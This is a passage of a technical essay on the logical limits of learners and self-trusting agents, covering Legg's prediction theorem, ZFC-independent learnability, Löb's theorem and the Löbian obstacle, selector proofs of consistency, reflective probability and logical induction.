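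A learner that reasons in this larger system could therefore prove its own range, but it could not check the axiom the proof depends on. If its designer had miscopied one digit of h, the learner could follow the same steps to a false conclusion. An outside engineer who relies only on F is in no better position, because Legg's proof applies whether the learner or someone else is looking for a proof of the learner's range.

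A narrower range can be provably learnable and still very wide. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps. Given a record of n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that agrees with the record to predict the next bit. The proof is half a page long and involves no unverifiable number. The same method works if the limit is raised from 2ⁿ to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or to any computable function that grows faster still.

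So the sequences that make a learner's range impossible to prove take an enormous time to generate, and Legg calls them practically impossible to compute. A learner that could not learn to predict them would lose little that anyone could observe a computer producing. This seems to me the most important limit on what the theorem implies for real learners, but the provable predictor is no more practical than the unprovable one. For a record of 100 bits, the provable predictor would take up to 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make one prediction.

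If we also limit the predictor's running time, the original difficulty returns, because the sequence it always gets wrong takes only slightly longer to generate than its predictions.

A long program doesn't guarantee a wide range either. A neural network with billions of parameters is far longer than any plausible threshold, but to have range 1,000 it would have to learn the output of every program of up to 1,000 bits, and no existing network comes close. The theorem therefore leaves open whether someone could prove a range claim about such a network. Legg expects complex predictors to become hard to analyse long before proof becomes impossible in principle, so their development has to be mainly experimental.

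The theorem also does not restrict the other kinds of claim about a bias. Anyone who can wait long enough can find out what the predictor with the correct h will predict after a given record by running it. And a wide range does not guarantee fit, since a predictor with range n may make an enormous number of errors before it settles down.

### Rice's theorem and the single learner

Another argument for pessimism applies even to simple learners. It modifies the learner built earlier from an arbitrary program P. Given a record of n bits, the modified learner repeats the last bit if P is still running after n steps and predicts 0 if P has halted. It can learn the sequence 1111… if and only if P never halts, so no procedure can determine, for every learner, whether it can learn 1111….

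Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property. Being able to learn 1111… and having range n are two such properties.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every learner. For one particular learner, the answer is either yes or no, so a program that simply prints "yes" or one that simply prints "no" is correct, and the theorem doesn't imply that it is hard to find out which. People have proved range claims about many learners, and a designer can choose to build only learners that come with such a proof. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list Rice's theorem among the limits of deduction and conclude that these limits rule out 100% guarantees of security.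 That is right for a checker that has to judge every possible program, but it doesn't follow for a system designed to be easy to check.

However, ZFC cannot settle what some individual learners are able to learn. Suppose it could settle, for every program P, whether the learner built from P can learn 1111…. Then a computer could answer the question for any P by searching through ZFC's proofs, which would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so for infinitely many of these learners ZFC proves neither answer, provided that what it proves about whole numbers is true. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) applies this reasoning to the more general question of whether a set of hypotheses is learnable at all.

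### When learnability itself is beyond proof

Before building anything, a designer may want to know whether any learner could succeed with a given set of hypotheses. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, found a case in which ZFC can't settle this question. A journal version drew wide attention in 2019. In their problem, the learner sees points between 0 and 1 drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution. It must return a finite set of points that captures nearly as much probability as any finite set could. Similarly, a website might try to choose the group of people most likely to include its next visitor.

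The team translated this task into a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and passes some of them on to Bob, who must return a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. The task is learnable if, for some fixed k, Alice never needs to send more than k points. With whole numbers, one point is enough, because she can send the largest and Bob can return every whole number up to it. With points between 0 and 1, such a k exists if and only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between the size of the whole numbers and the size of that interval. ZFC is compatible with there being finitely many or infinitely many, assuming it is consistent.

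This result requires generous assumptions. The "learner" can be any mathematical function from samples to sets, even one that no program could compute, and the probabilities must be concentrated on a countable set of points (one that can be listed as first, second, third and so on). Ben-David and colleagues accept that the case may not arise in practice. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, shows that no learner for this task is Borel measurable, a mild regularity condition that practically every function one could write down explicitly satisfies. He concludes that this kind of learning is impossible, rather than that its possibility is undecidable.

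Other cases have followed, most recently in Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*. In their problem, the learner sees only positive examples, such as confirmed cases of a disease, and must choose a rule from a fixed set. For one such set of rules, a learner that makes random choices provably succeeds, but ZFC doesn't settle whether a learner without randomness can. Here too the learners may be uncomputable. The result also requires an extremely large set of possible examples. If that set is countable, ZFC proves that three combinatorial conditions determine exactly when learning is possible. The possible inputs to a digital computer form a countable set, because each is a finite string of bits.

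Caro's *Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) uses only whole numbers, computable functions and the most common definition of learnability, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, with no exotic infinities. A set of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable if some learner, given enough random examples, will very probably do almost as well as the best function in the set, and if the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how they are distributed. The sets Caro considers are PAC learnable exactly when their *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the functions in the set can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes from k upwards" have dimension 1, because no such rule labels a smaller number yes and a larger one no.

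Caro builds a set of functions from a program M. On input n, the functions may take any value if M hasn't halted within n steps, and must be 0 otherwise. If M halts after K steps, the VC dimension is K. If M never halts, the dimension is infinite and the set isn't learnable. An algorithm that could decide learnability for every computable set of functions would therefore solve the halting problem.

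He builds another set of functions from a formal system F by listing all pairs of F's theorems. Every function in the set must output 0 on input n unless one theorem in the nth pair is the negation of the other. If F is consistent, no such pair exists, so the set contains only the function that is always 0, and a learner that always answers 0 is perfect. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so infinitely many pairs are contradictory. The functions can then differ on those inputs in every possible way, and the set is not learnable. The set is therefore learnable if and only if F is consistent, and a consistent F with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

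Sterkenburg notes that most experts on the foundations of mathematics would say that questions like Caro's have a definite answer, even when ZFC doesn't settle them, but disagree about whether questions about the sizes of infinity do. The answer in Caro's example is even fairly clear, because anyone who trusts ZFC enough to rely on its proofs presumably believes that it is consistent, and should be just as confident that the set built from ZFC is learnable.

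## The view that a reasoner cannot vouch for its own reasoning, and the replies from logic

Like ZFC, a learner that reaches its conclusions by proof cannot prove that its axioms are consistent if they are in fact consistent. This limit matters in practice when the learner has to rely on a proof it hasn't seen, such as one that a copy of itself will find tomorrow.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a system with axioms for adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. A fixed code turns every formula and proof into a number, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. One of these is Con(PA), the statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The same holds for any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and has axioms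 that a program can list.

In 1955 Martin Hugo Löb proved a more general result. Let T be such a system, and write □P for "T proves P". The reflection principle for P is □P → P, which means "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem is that T proves □P → P only if T proves P. So T can prove that a proof of P would be reliable only if it already proves P.

The argument uses three facts about proofs in T:

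1. If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite computation that T can reproduce.
2. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because anyone can join the two proofs.
3. T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

It also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P" (in symbols, L ↔ (□L → P)). The trick behind the self-printing program produces such a sentence.

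Now assume that T proves □P → P, and suppose for a moment that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". It also proves that it proves L, so it proves P. By the assumption, P is true. This shows that if T proves L, then P. But that is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L. Since the whole argument works inside T, T does prove L, and P follows. In symbols, T proves each of these lines:

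1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by the first fact
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by the second fact
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by the second fact
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P
8. L, from line 7 by the construction of L
9. □L, from line 8 by the first fact
10. P, from lines 7 and 9

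Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

The restriction disappears once a particular proof is available. For any given number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, then T proves P, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, T can prove that by computation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits this observation to Gödel. T cannot in general prove the single statement that the conditional holds for every n.

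### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. Suppose agent M₁ acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to switch on a successor, M₂, that reasons in T and follows the same rule. By reading M₂'s code, M₁ can prove that M₂ will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. But M₁ must also prove that the action is safe, so it needs the reflection principle for every action M₂ might take, which says that if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves that principle only for actions it already proves safe, so if T proved it for all of them, T would prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones. M₁ therefore cannot approve M₂, even though M₂ reasons exactly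 as M₁ does, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

M₁ could get around the obstacle by working out and checking each of M₂'s actions beforehand, but then it would hardly need M₂. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, therefore require that results about trust cover cases where the first agent cannot predict what the second will do. They say that properties "tile" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles.

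The problem can also arise without a successor that acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that is allowed to act once it has established a sentence A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but it can't infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already concluded that the check will succeed. In another case, the machine may have a short proof that A is provable, while the proof of A is too long for any computer to write out.

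A designer could handle both cases by letting a proof of □A permit whatever a proof of A permits. That rule still fails when the machine proves "A or □A" without proving either half. It also fails when the machine proves that T proves A(n) for every number n, but can't prove "for every n, A(n)". Letting the machine ignore every mention of provability could lead it to false conclusions. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to what PA proves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

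### Weaker successors

The simplest repair gives each agent more axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA). Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₀. But that successor can't approve another agent like itself, so a line of agents that starts with T₁₀₀ can pass on approval only a hundred times. Logicians can extend the sequence of theories beyond all the finite levels, but any line of agents that moves down it still ends after finitely many steps.

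Each step down also loses theorems. In one game, Hercules cuts heads off a tree-shaped hydra, which grows new ones according to fixed rules. T₀ can prove that Hercules beats any particular hydra, but not that he beats every hydra. T₁ can prove the general statement because T₀ proves that it has a proof for each case, and T₁'s extra axioms let it infer from this that every case is true. An agent that wants to build a better version of itself would therefore have to give that version a weaker theory.

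### The procrastination paradox

Each system Tₙ could instead contain the axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so that no agent needs a weaker successor. But the simplest version of this arrangement is inconsistent. Raising every index in a proof by one turns a proof in Tₙ into a proof in Tₙ₊₁. Tₙ can therefore prove that its own theorems about ordinary arithmetic are theorems of Tₙ₊₁, and so are true. It follows by Löb's theorem that Tₙ proves everything.

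Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent version. In their construction, Tₙ treats the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ as true only on the condition that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. A computation can confirm this condition for any particular n. But Tₙ cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so the argument that raises every index no longer works. A strange consequence is that each system in the ladder proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent.

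Even this consistent sequence of theories can lead to the procrastination paradox. Suppose there is one agent for each day, forever, and at least one of them must press a button. Agent n presses it unless it can prove in Tₙ that a later agent will. From the code of agent n+1, agent n can prove that agent n+1 will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. The axioms of Tₙ imply that the conclusion of such a proof is true. Agent n can therefore prove that someone will press the button after day n, so it doesn't press it. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

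The systems remain consistent, but each proves a false statement about the button. The agents approve too much, which is the opposite of the problem the Löbian obstacle creates. A final day would remove the paradox, since the last agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. A designer therefore needs more than a consistent way for each agent to rely on the next, because the agents may rely on one another forever without any of them achieving the goal.

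### Agents with limited time and memory

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a real learner can only find fairly short ones. For a fixed limit of k symbols, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P" by checking every candidate proof, and there are often shorter ways to prove it. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, recalls Pavel Pudlák's result that PA can rule out every contradiction of up to m symbols with a proof whose length grows only polynomially with m. A learner can therefore certify its own short proofs, using a separate proof for each length limit.

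In 2016 Andrew Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem applies to agents with limited resources. It concerns a family of statements p(k), one for each number k, and a limit on proof length that grows with k. Suppose a formal system T can prove, with a single general argument, that for every large k, p(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit. If the limit grows fast enough, T then proves p(k) for every large k. So restricting an agent to short proofs doesn't let it show with one argument that everything it proves that way is true.

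Critch used this result to make two programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, an approach that Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, says "leans into Löb". The programs read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds, within its limit, a proof that the other will cooperate. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. T can prove this from their code, so by the bounded theorem T also proves P, and the programs cooperate. They don't need to be copies of each other. In some earlier schemes, each program checked whether its opponent was identical to itself, so even a trivial difference could prevent cooperation.

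The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten fails through the same mechanism that lets these programs succeed. If it finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing, it takes the five, which makes the claim true. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by Löb's theorem, such a proof must therefore exist. A learner that acts on proofs about itself can thus reach a conclusion about its own behaviour that is true only because the learner reached it.

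### What a learner can still prove

Because of Löb's theorem, a learner can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. But the theorem doesn't prevent the learner from stating its prior, because "I give 'repeat 011' a probability of 3/4" is a fact about its code. The learner can also prove many particular facts about what that code does. For example, the learner that repeats the last bit can prove in PA a full description of its behaviour and its exact range.

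A learner can prove that it will assert only what its axioms imply, but it can't prove from those axioms that everything it asserts will be true. Human mathematicians can't prove this from their axioms either, and they can still use the axioms without such a proof.

A proof of one's own consistency would also be weaker evidence than it sounds. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) in T should not reassure anyone who seriously doubts T. The inability to prove one's own consistency therefore matters in practice mainly for an agent that has to approve a reasoner in advance, whether a successor, an assistant or its own future self. Logicians have proposed several ways to lessen this problem.

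### Systems too weak for Gödel's theorem

Gödel's theorem applies only to theories that contain a certain amount of arithmetic, so one reply is to reason in a weaker theory. But as Pakhomov (2019) explains in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, Pudlák showed that the theorem applies even to Robinson arithmetic, which is PA without induction. Dan Willard avoided the theorem by building systems that can't prove that every number has a successor (a next number). These systems prove their own consistency, but some of their axioms refer to themselves in a rather artificial way.

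Pakhomov's own system is more natural. It is a set theory with a separate axiom for each number, stating that 0 exists, that 1 exists, and so on, but it doesn't prove that every number has a successor. Any proof in the system uses only finitely many axioms, and any finite selection of these axioms is true in some finite world. The rules of logic preserve truth, so a proof from those axioms can't end in a contradiction, which is true in no world. Pakhomov shows that the system can prove its own consistency with a version of this argument.

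The system lacks some elementary mathematics. It allows for the possibility that there is a largest number, and that two sets exist without a set of all the pairs drawn from them. A learner restricted to it couldn't prove that a record of data can always grow by one more bit, which the usual theory of learning assumes. The system's proof about itself also establishes only consistency, and a consistent system can still prove that a dangerous action is safe. M₁ needs to establish that M₂'s conclusions about safety are true, so this reply does not let M₁ approve M₂.

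### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and changes what the agent affirms about its theorems. He adds a predicate, "is assertible", for sentences that someone has a perfect rational justification for asserting. His axioms include "if A, then A is assertible", but not "if A is assertible, then A". The logic is intuitionistic, so it doesn't assume "A or not A" for every sentence that mentions assertibility.

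A system of this kind can prove that all its theorems are assertible. One special axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible, and the rule "if A, then A is assertible" shows that the special axiom is assertible too. The system then proves that any step of a proof from assertible sentences gives an assertible sentence. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. A sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" doesn't produce a contradiction, although it would if the system also had the step from "A is assertible" to A.

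To make this useful to an agent, Weaver adds a licensing rule: if the agent may take an action on the basis of A, it may also take it on the basis of "A is assertible". The machine can now act on its assistant's report, because a provable sentence is assertible. The rule also covers the proof too long to write out, the proof of "A or □A", and the case where T proves A(n) for each n separately.

The agent never proves that its theorems are true. Its designer lets it act on a weaker result, a proof that a sentence is assertible, and this is safe only if the original axioms are sound. Weaver proves that if those axioms are true, the enlarged system proves no false sentence of arithmetic and doesn't prove any such sentence assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if the designer starts from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every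 sentence is then assertible, so the licensing rule permits every action that has a licensing condition. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove its own starting axioms sound, which it can't do.

Weaver acknowledges that a successor that acts on its own is harder to handle, because M₁ has to approve all of its future judgements at once. He suggests either restricting the successor to finding proofs or giving each agent a different condition for acting. Under the second option, the first agent must prove that its action makes success assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that…"), the second κ₂ times over, and so on, where each κ is one less than the κ before it. If κ₁ were an ordinary number such as 1,000, the sequence would run out after about a thousand agents. Weaver avoids this by never giving the κs definite values, and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some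 unspecified very large number. He accepts that this is nonstandard, but doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

### Logics of knowledge without introspection

Philosophers and game theorists usually describe ideal agents with logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach argues that the most popular of these logics fail for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. These logics commonly assume that an agent knows everything the logic proves, that it knows whatever follows from what it knows, and that if it knows P, it knows that it knows P (positive introspection). If □P means "the agent knows P", these assumptions match the three facts in the proof of Löb's theorem. Most such logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the reflection principle for every P. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones.

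A similar problem arises for belief, even though beliefs can be false. A standard assumption is that the agent never believes a contradiction. Since this assumption is a theorem of the logic, the agent believes it too, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. In his preferred logic, knowledge is still true and beliefs are still consistent, and an agent believes P only if its other beliefs are consistent with its knowing P. This is a serious drawback for a learner that is supposed to describe itself, because the logic no longer guarantees that the learner is aware of what it knows or believes.

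The remedy is also incomplete. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so the agent would not know N. Therefore the agent does not know N. That is equivalent to N, so the logic has proved N. But the agent knows everything the logic proves, so it knows N, which is a contradiction. This argument, a form of the knower paradox, does not use positive introspection.

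Ahrenbach shows that his logics don't imply Löb's theorem by constructing small models in which it fails, but no such model can contain the sentence N. He also insists that a logic for human-like agents has to allow self-referential sentences. If N is one of them, his logics of knowledge are inconsistent. A designer would also have to drop the assumption that whatever the agent knows is true, drop the assumption that it knows every theorem, or ban sentences such as N.

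### Proving consistency case by case

The most ambitious reply is that PA can prove its own consistency. In *The Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2020) argues that the formula Con(PA) is the wrong way to express that consistency. The axioms of PA also hold in unintended models, which contain infinite "numbers" as well as the ordinary ones. In some of these models, an infinite number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", though it corresponds to no actual proof. PA can't exclude such numbers, so Artemov thinks Con(PA) demands too much. He takes consistency to require only that no actual, finite proof ends in a contradiction.

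He therefore replaces the single formula with a series: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. A *selector proof* of the series has two parts. The first is a program, the selector, that takes any number n and returns a proof in PA of the statement about n. The second is one ordinary proof in PA that the selector always succeeds.

The selector relies on partial definitions of truth. No formula of PA defines truth for all of PA's sentences, but for each level of complexity, some formula defines truth for sentences up to that level. Given a proof d, the selector finds a level high enough to cover every line of d. It then shows that the axioms used in d are true at that level and that each step preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 isn't true at any level, it can't be the last line of d.

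Mathematicians accept proofs of this form elsewhere. Complete induction is the principle that if a property holds of each number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. PA can't express this for all properties in one formula, so textbooks give a recipe that yields a proof for each property. Artemov wants consistency to be treated the same way.

An obvious objection is that a much simpler selector also works. It checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't, the selector returns the computation that shows this. If n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector uses the contradiction to prove that n does not code such a proof. This selector would work equally well in an inconsistent system. Weaver had used the same argument in 2013, citing earlier work by Solomon Feferman, to show that no consistent system of this kind can always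 pass from "T proves A(n) for every n" to "for every n, A(n)".

Artemov answers that a consistency proof needs both an informal mathematical argument and a formal version of it. The argument from partial truth meets this requirement, but the simpler selector has no informal argument behind it. Grobner makes the same distinction and extends the better kind of selector from PA to ZF and many other systems. His selector lists the finitely many axioms used in a given proof, then uses a proof that those axioms are consistent to show that the given proof does not end in a contradiction.

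Gadsby's results show that the formal part establishes little by itself. For any property that a computation can check for each number, T has a selector proof that every number has the property exactly when ordinary arithmetic proves "if T is consistent, then every number has the property". If the property is "does not code a contradiction in T", the statement to be proved is "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivial. All the evidence for consistency must therefore come from the informal argument. That argument uses PA's induction axioms for formulas of every level of complexity, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts those axioms. But it does show that someone who accepts PA needs no further principles to rule out any given contradiction.

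Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed another limit, that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Gadsby's equivalence explains this, since PA does not prove that its own consistency implies the consistency of the stronger system. PA can prove this implication for some slightly stronger systems, but building one selector proof on another proves nothing more. Gadsby also shows that if all the selector's proofs use one fixed finite set of PA's axioms, PA proves the general statement in the ordinary way. A selector for PA's consistency must therefore use more and more induction axioms as the proofs it is applied to become more complex.

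Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only consistency proofs that stay within such a finite set. He accepts the theorem but calls the broader belief that systems can't prove their own consistency a mistake, and says correcting it removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

### Acting on an unseen proof

Selector proofs would not by themselves allow Weaver's machine to act on its assistant's report. A selector needs a particular number as input, but the machine learns from the report only that some number codes a proof of A, not which one. If the assistant hands over the proof, the machine can check it directly and doesn't need a selector. Showing that the proof doesn't end in 0 = 1 also wouldn't establish A. Grobner states that selector proofs give no general step from "T proves A" to A.

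A designer could add a rule that lets an agent act on a selector proof as if it were a proof of the general statement. M₁ could then approve M₂, because for each possible proof x and each action, T proves "if x is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe", and T also proves that it can do this in every case. But if a computation can check whether an action is safe, Gadsby's equivalence means that a selector proof is equivalent to an ordinary proof that assumes T is consistent. The rule would make M₁ act as though it had that assumption as an axiom. This may be reasonable, since few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, but the designer supplies the grounds for the assumption. Artemov's claim about AI therefore holds for checking proofs that a system has already produced, which is what he means by "self-verification of their actual derivations", but not for approving a reasoner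 before its proofs exist.

All these replies require the agent to prove something before it relies on its own reasoning. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues follow him by studying agents that rely on degrees of belief instead.

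## The view that a reasoner can trust itself once it gives up certainty

Löb's theorem applies to reasoners that accept a statement only when they have proved it. A reasoner with degrees of belief can make the weaker claim that what it comes to believe strongly is probably true. Researchers at MIRI first showed that a reasoner can have almost exact beliefs about its own probabilities without contradiction, and then found an algorithm that learns such beliefs.

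### Beliefs about one's own probabilities

In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. If one did, it would also contain a liar sentence, equivalent to "this sentence is not true". Logicians usually respond by describing the truths of one language in a richer language, or by treating some sentences as neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that the second approach leaves many harmless self-referential statements undefined along with the paradoxes. It announced work by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who instead gave every sentence a probability.

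Let P(φ) be the probability that the reasoner gives to the sentence φ. The reasoner's language has a symbol for P, so the reasoner can also give probabilities to sentences such as "P(φ) is between 0.6 and 0.8". P has to be coherent, which means that some way of spreading a total weight of 1 over possible worlds makes P(φ) the weight of the worlds where φ is true. The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why the most natural requirement on such a reasoner fails. It would hold for every φ and all fractions a and b:

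a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Suppose P(G) is less than 1. By the requirement, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is less than 1. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. Now suppose P(G) is 1. Then the reasoner is certain that P(G) is less than 1, so by the requirement P(G) is less than 1, which is also a contradiction.

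Christiano and his co-authors kept only the left-to-right implication, which says that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. This implies a weaker converse. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "P(φ) is at least a and at most b", then that sentence is true.

Now let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.7". If P(G) were below 0.7, the reasoner would be certain of this and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were above 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.7. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies within any given margin of 0.7, such as between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it gives probability 0.7 to "P(G) < 0.7", because that sentence is equivalent to G. It avoids the contradiction because it remains unsure whether P(G) is just below 0.7.

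To show that such a P exists, the proof pairs each coherent P with all the coherent functions that assign the right probabilities to statements about P. A fixed-point theorem from topology then guarantees that at least one P is paired with itself, and so assigns the right probabilities to statements about itself. The proof gives no method for computing such a P.

### What such a reasoner cannot believe about itself

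The reasoner satisfies the one-way principle for every sentence, but it can't be certain that it does. For the first G, which is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", the one-way principle implies that P(G) is 1, since a lower value would make the reasoner certain of G. If the reasoner were certain of the principle and of its own coherence, it could use the same argument to become certain that P(G) is 1. But G is false if P(G) is 1, so the reasoner would be certain of both G and its negation.

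Giving up certainty doesn't help here. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent reasoner that satisfies the principle must give probability zero to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. The researchers had hoped that a reasoner could start with a small probability for this statement and build trust in itself by repeatedly conditioning on it, but a reasoner can't condition on a statement to which it gives probability zero. The reasoner can therefore be right about each of its credences while denying, with probability 1, the general claim that it is coherent and always right about them in this way.

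Another drawback is that a reasoner of this kind assigns probability 1 to worlds that contain infinite "numbers" besides the ordinary ones, as *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows. For example, if G is the sentence "P(G) < 0.7", the reasoner assigns G probability 0.7. In a world with only ordinary numbers, a P(G) within every margin of 0.7 must equal 0.7, which makes G false. So in the worlds where G is true, P(G) must fall short of 0.7 by an infinitely small amount.

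In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) instead gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, which for certain sentences is the full range from 0 to 1. She also restates the principle of introspection so that it stays consistent. The drawback is that the reasoner may have no definite credence to report.

### Prices as beliefs

A coherent reasoner has to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real learner can't meet this standard, even for facts about its own code. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to describe good beliefs for such a learner.

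They treat its beliefs as prices in a market:

1. A slow proof search adds sentences to a list of proved statements each day.
2. On day n, the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollars. This price is its degree of belief in φ. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise.
3. A trader is a program that looks at the prices each day and decides which shares to buy and sell. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a sale.
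4. The market values a trader's holdings in every way that is logically compatible with what the search has proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

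This requirement forces every price to settle eventually, because if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Now suppose an efficient program lists one theorem per day, and the reasoner keeps pricing the day's theorem at 0.9 or less. A trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least ten cents, and repeat this forever. So the reasoner must learn to price each listed theorem near 1 on the day it appears, perhaps long before the search finds the proof. If no efficient method can guess the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 0.10.

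A logical inductor that works with Peano arithmetic (PA) also comes to trust it in a limited way. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. But the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

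### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove that a program can meet the requirement. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders and, on day n, simulates the first n of them. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then adds all the orders together to form one large trader, the firm, giving weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to the copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars.

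Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell. Because the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is one dollar.

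If any efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its budgeted copies could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most two dollars in total on the other copies. The firm would then gain without limit, which the prices prevent.

### A credence of 0.70

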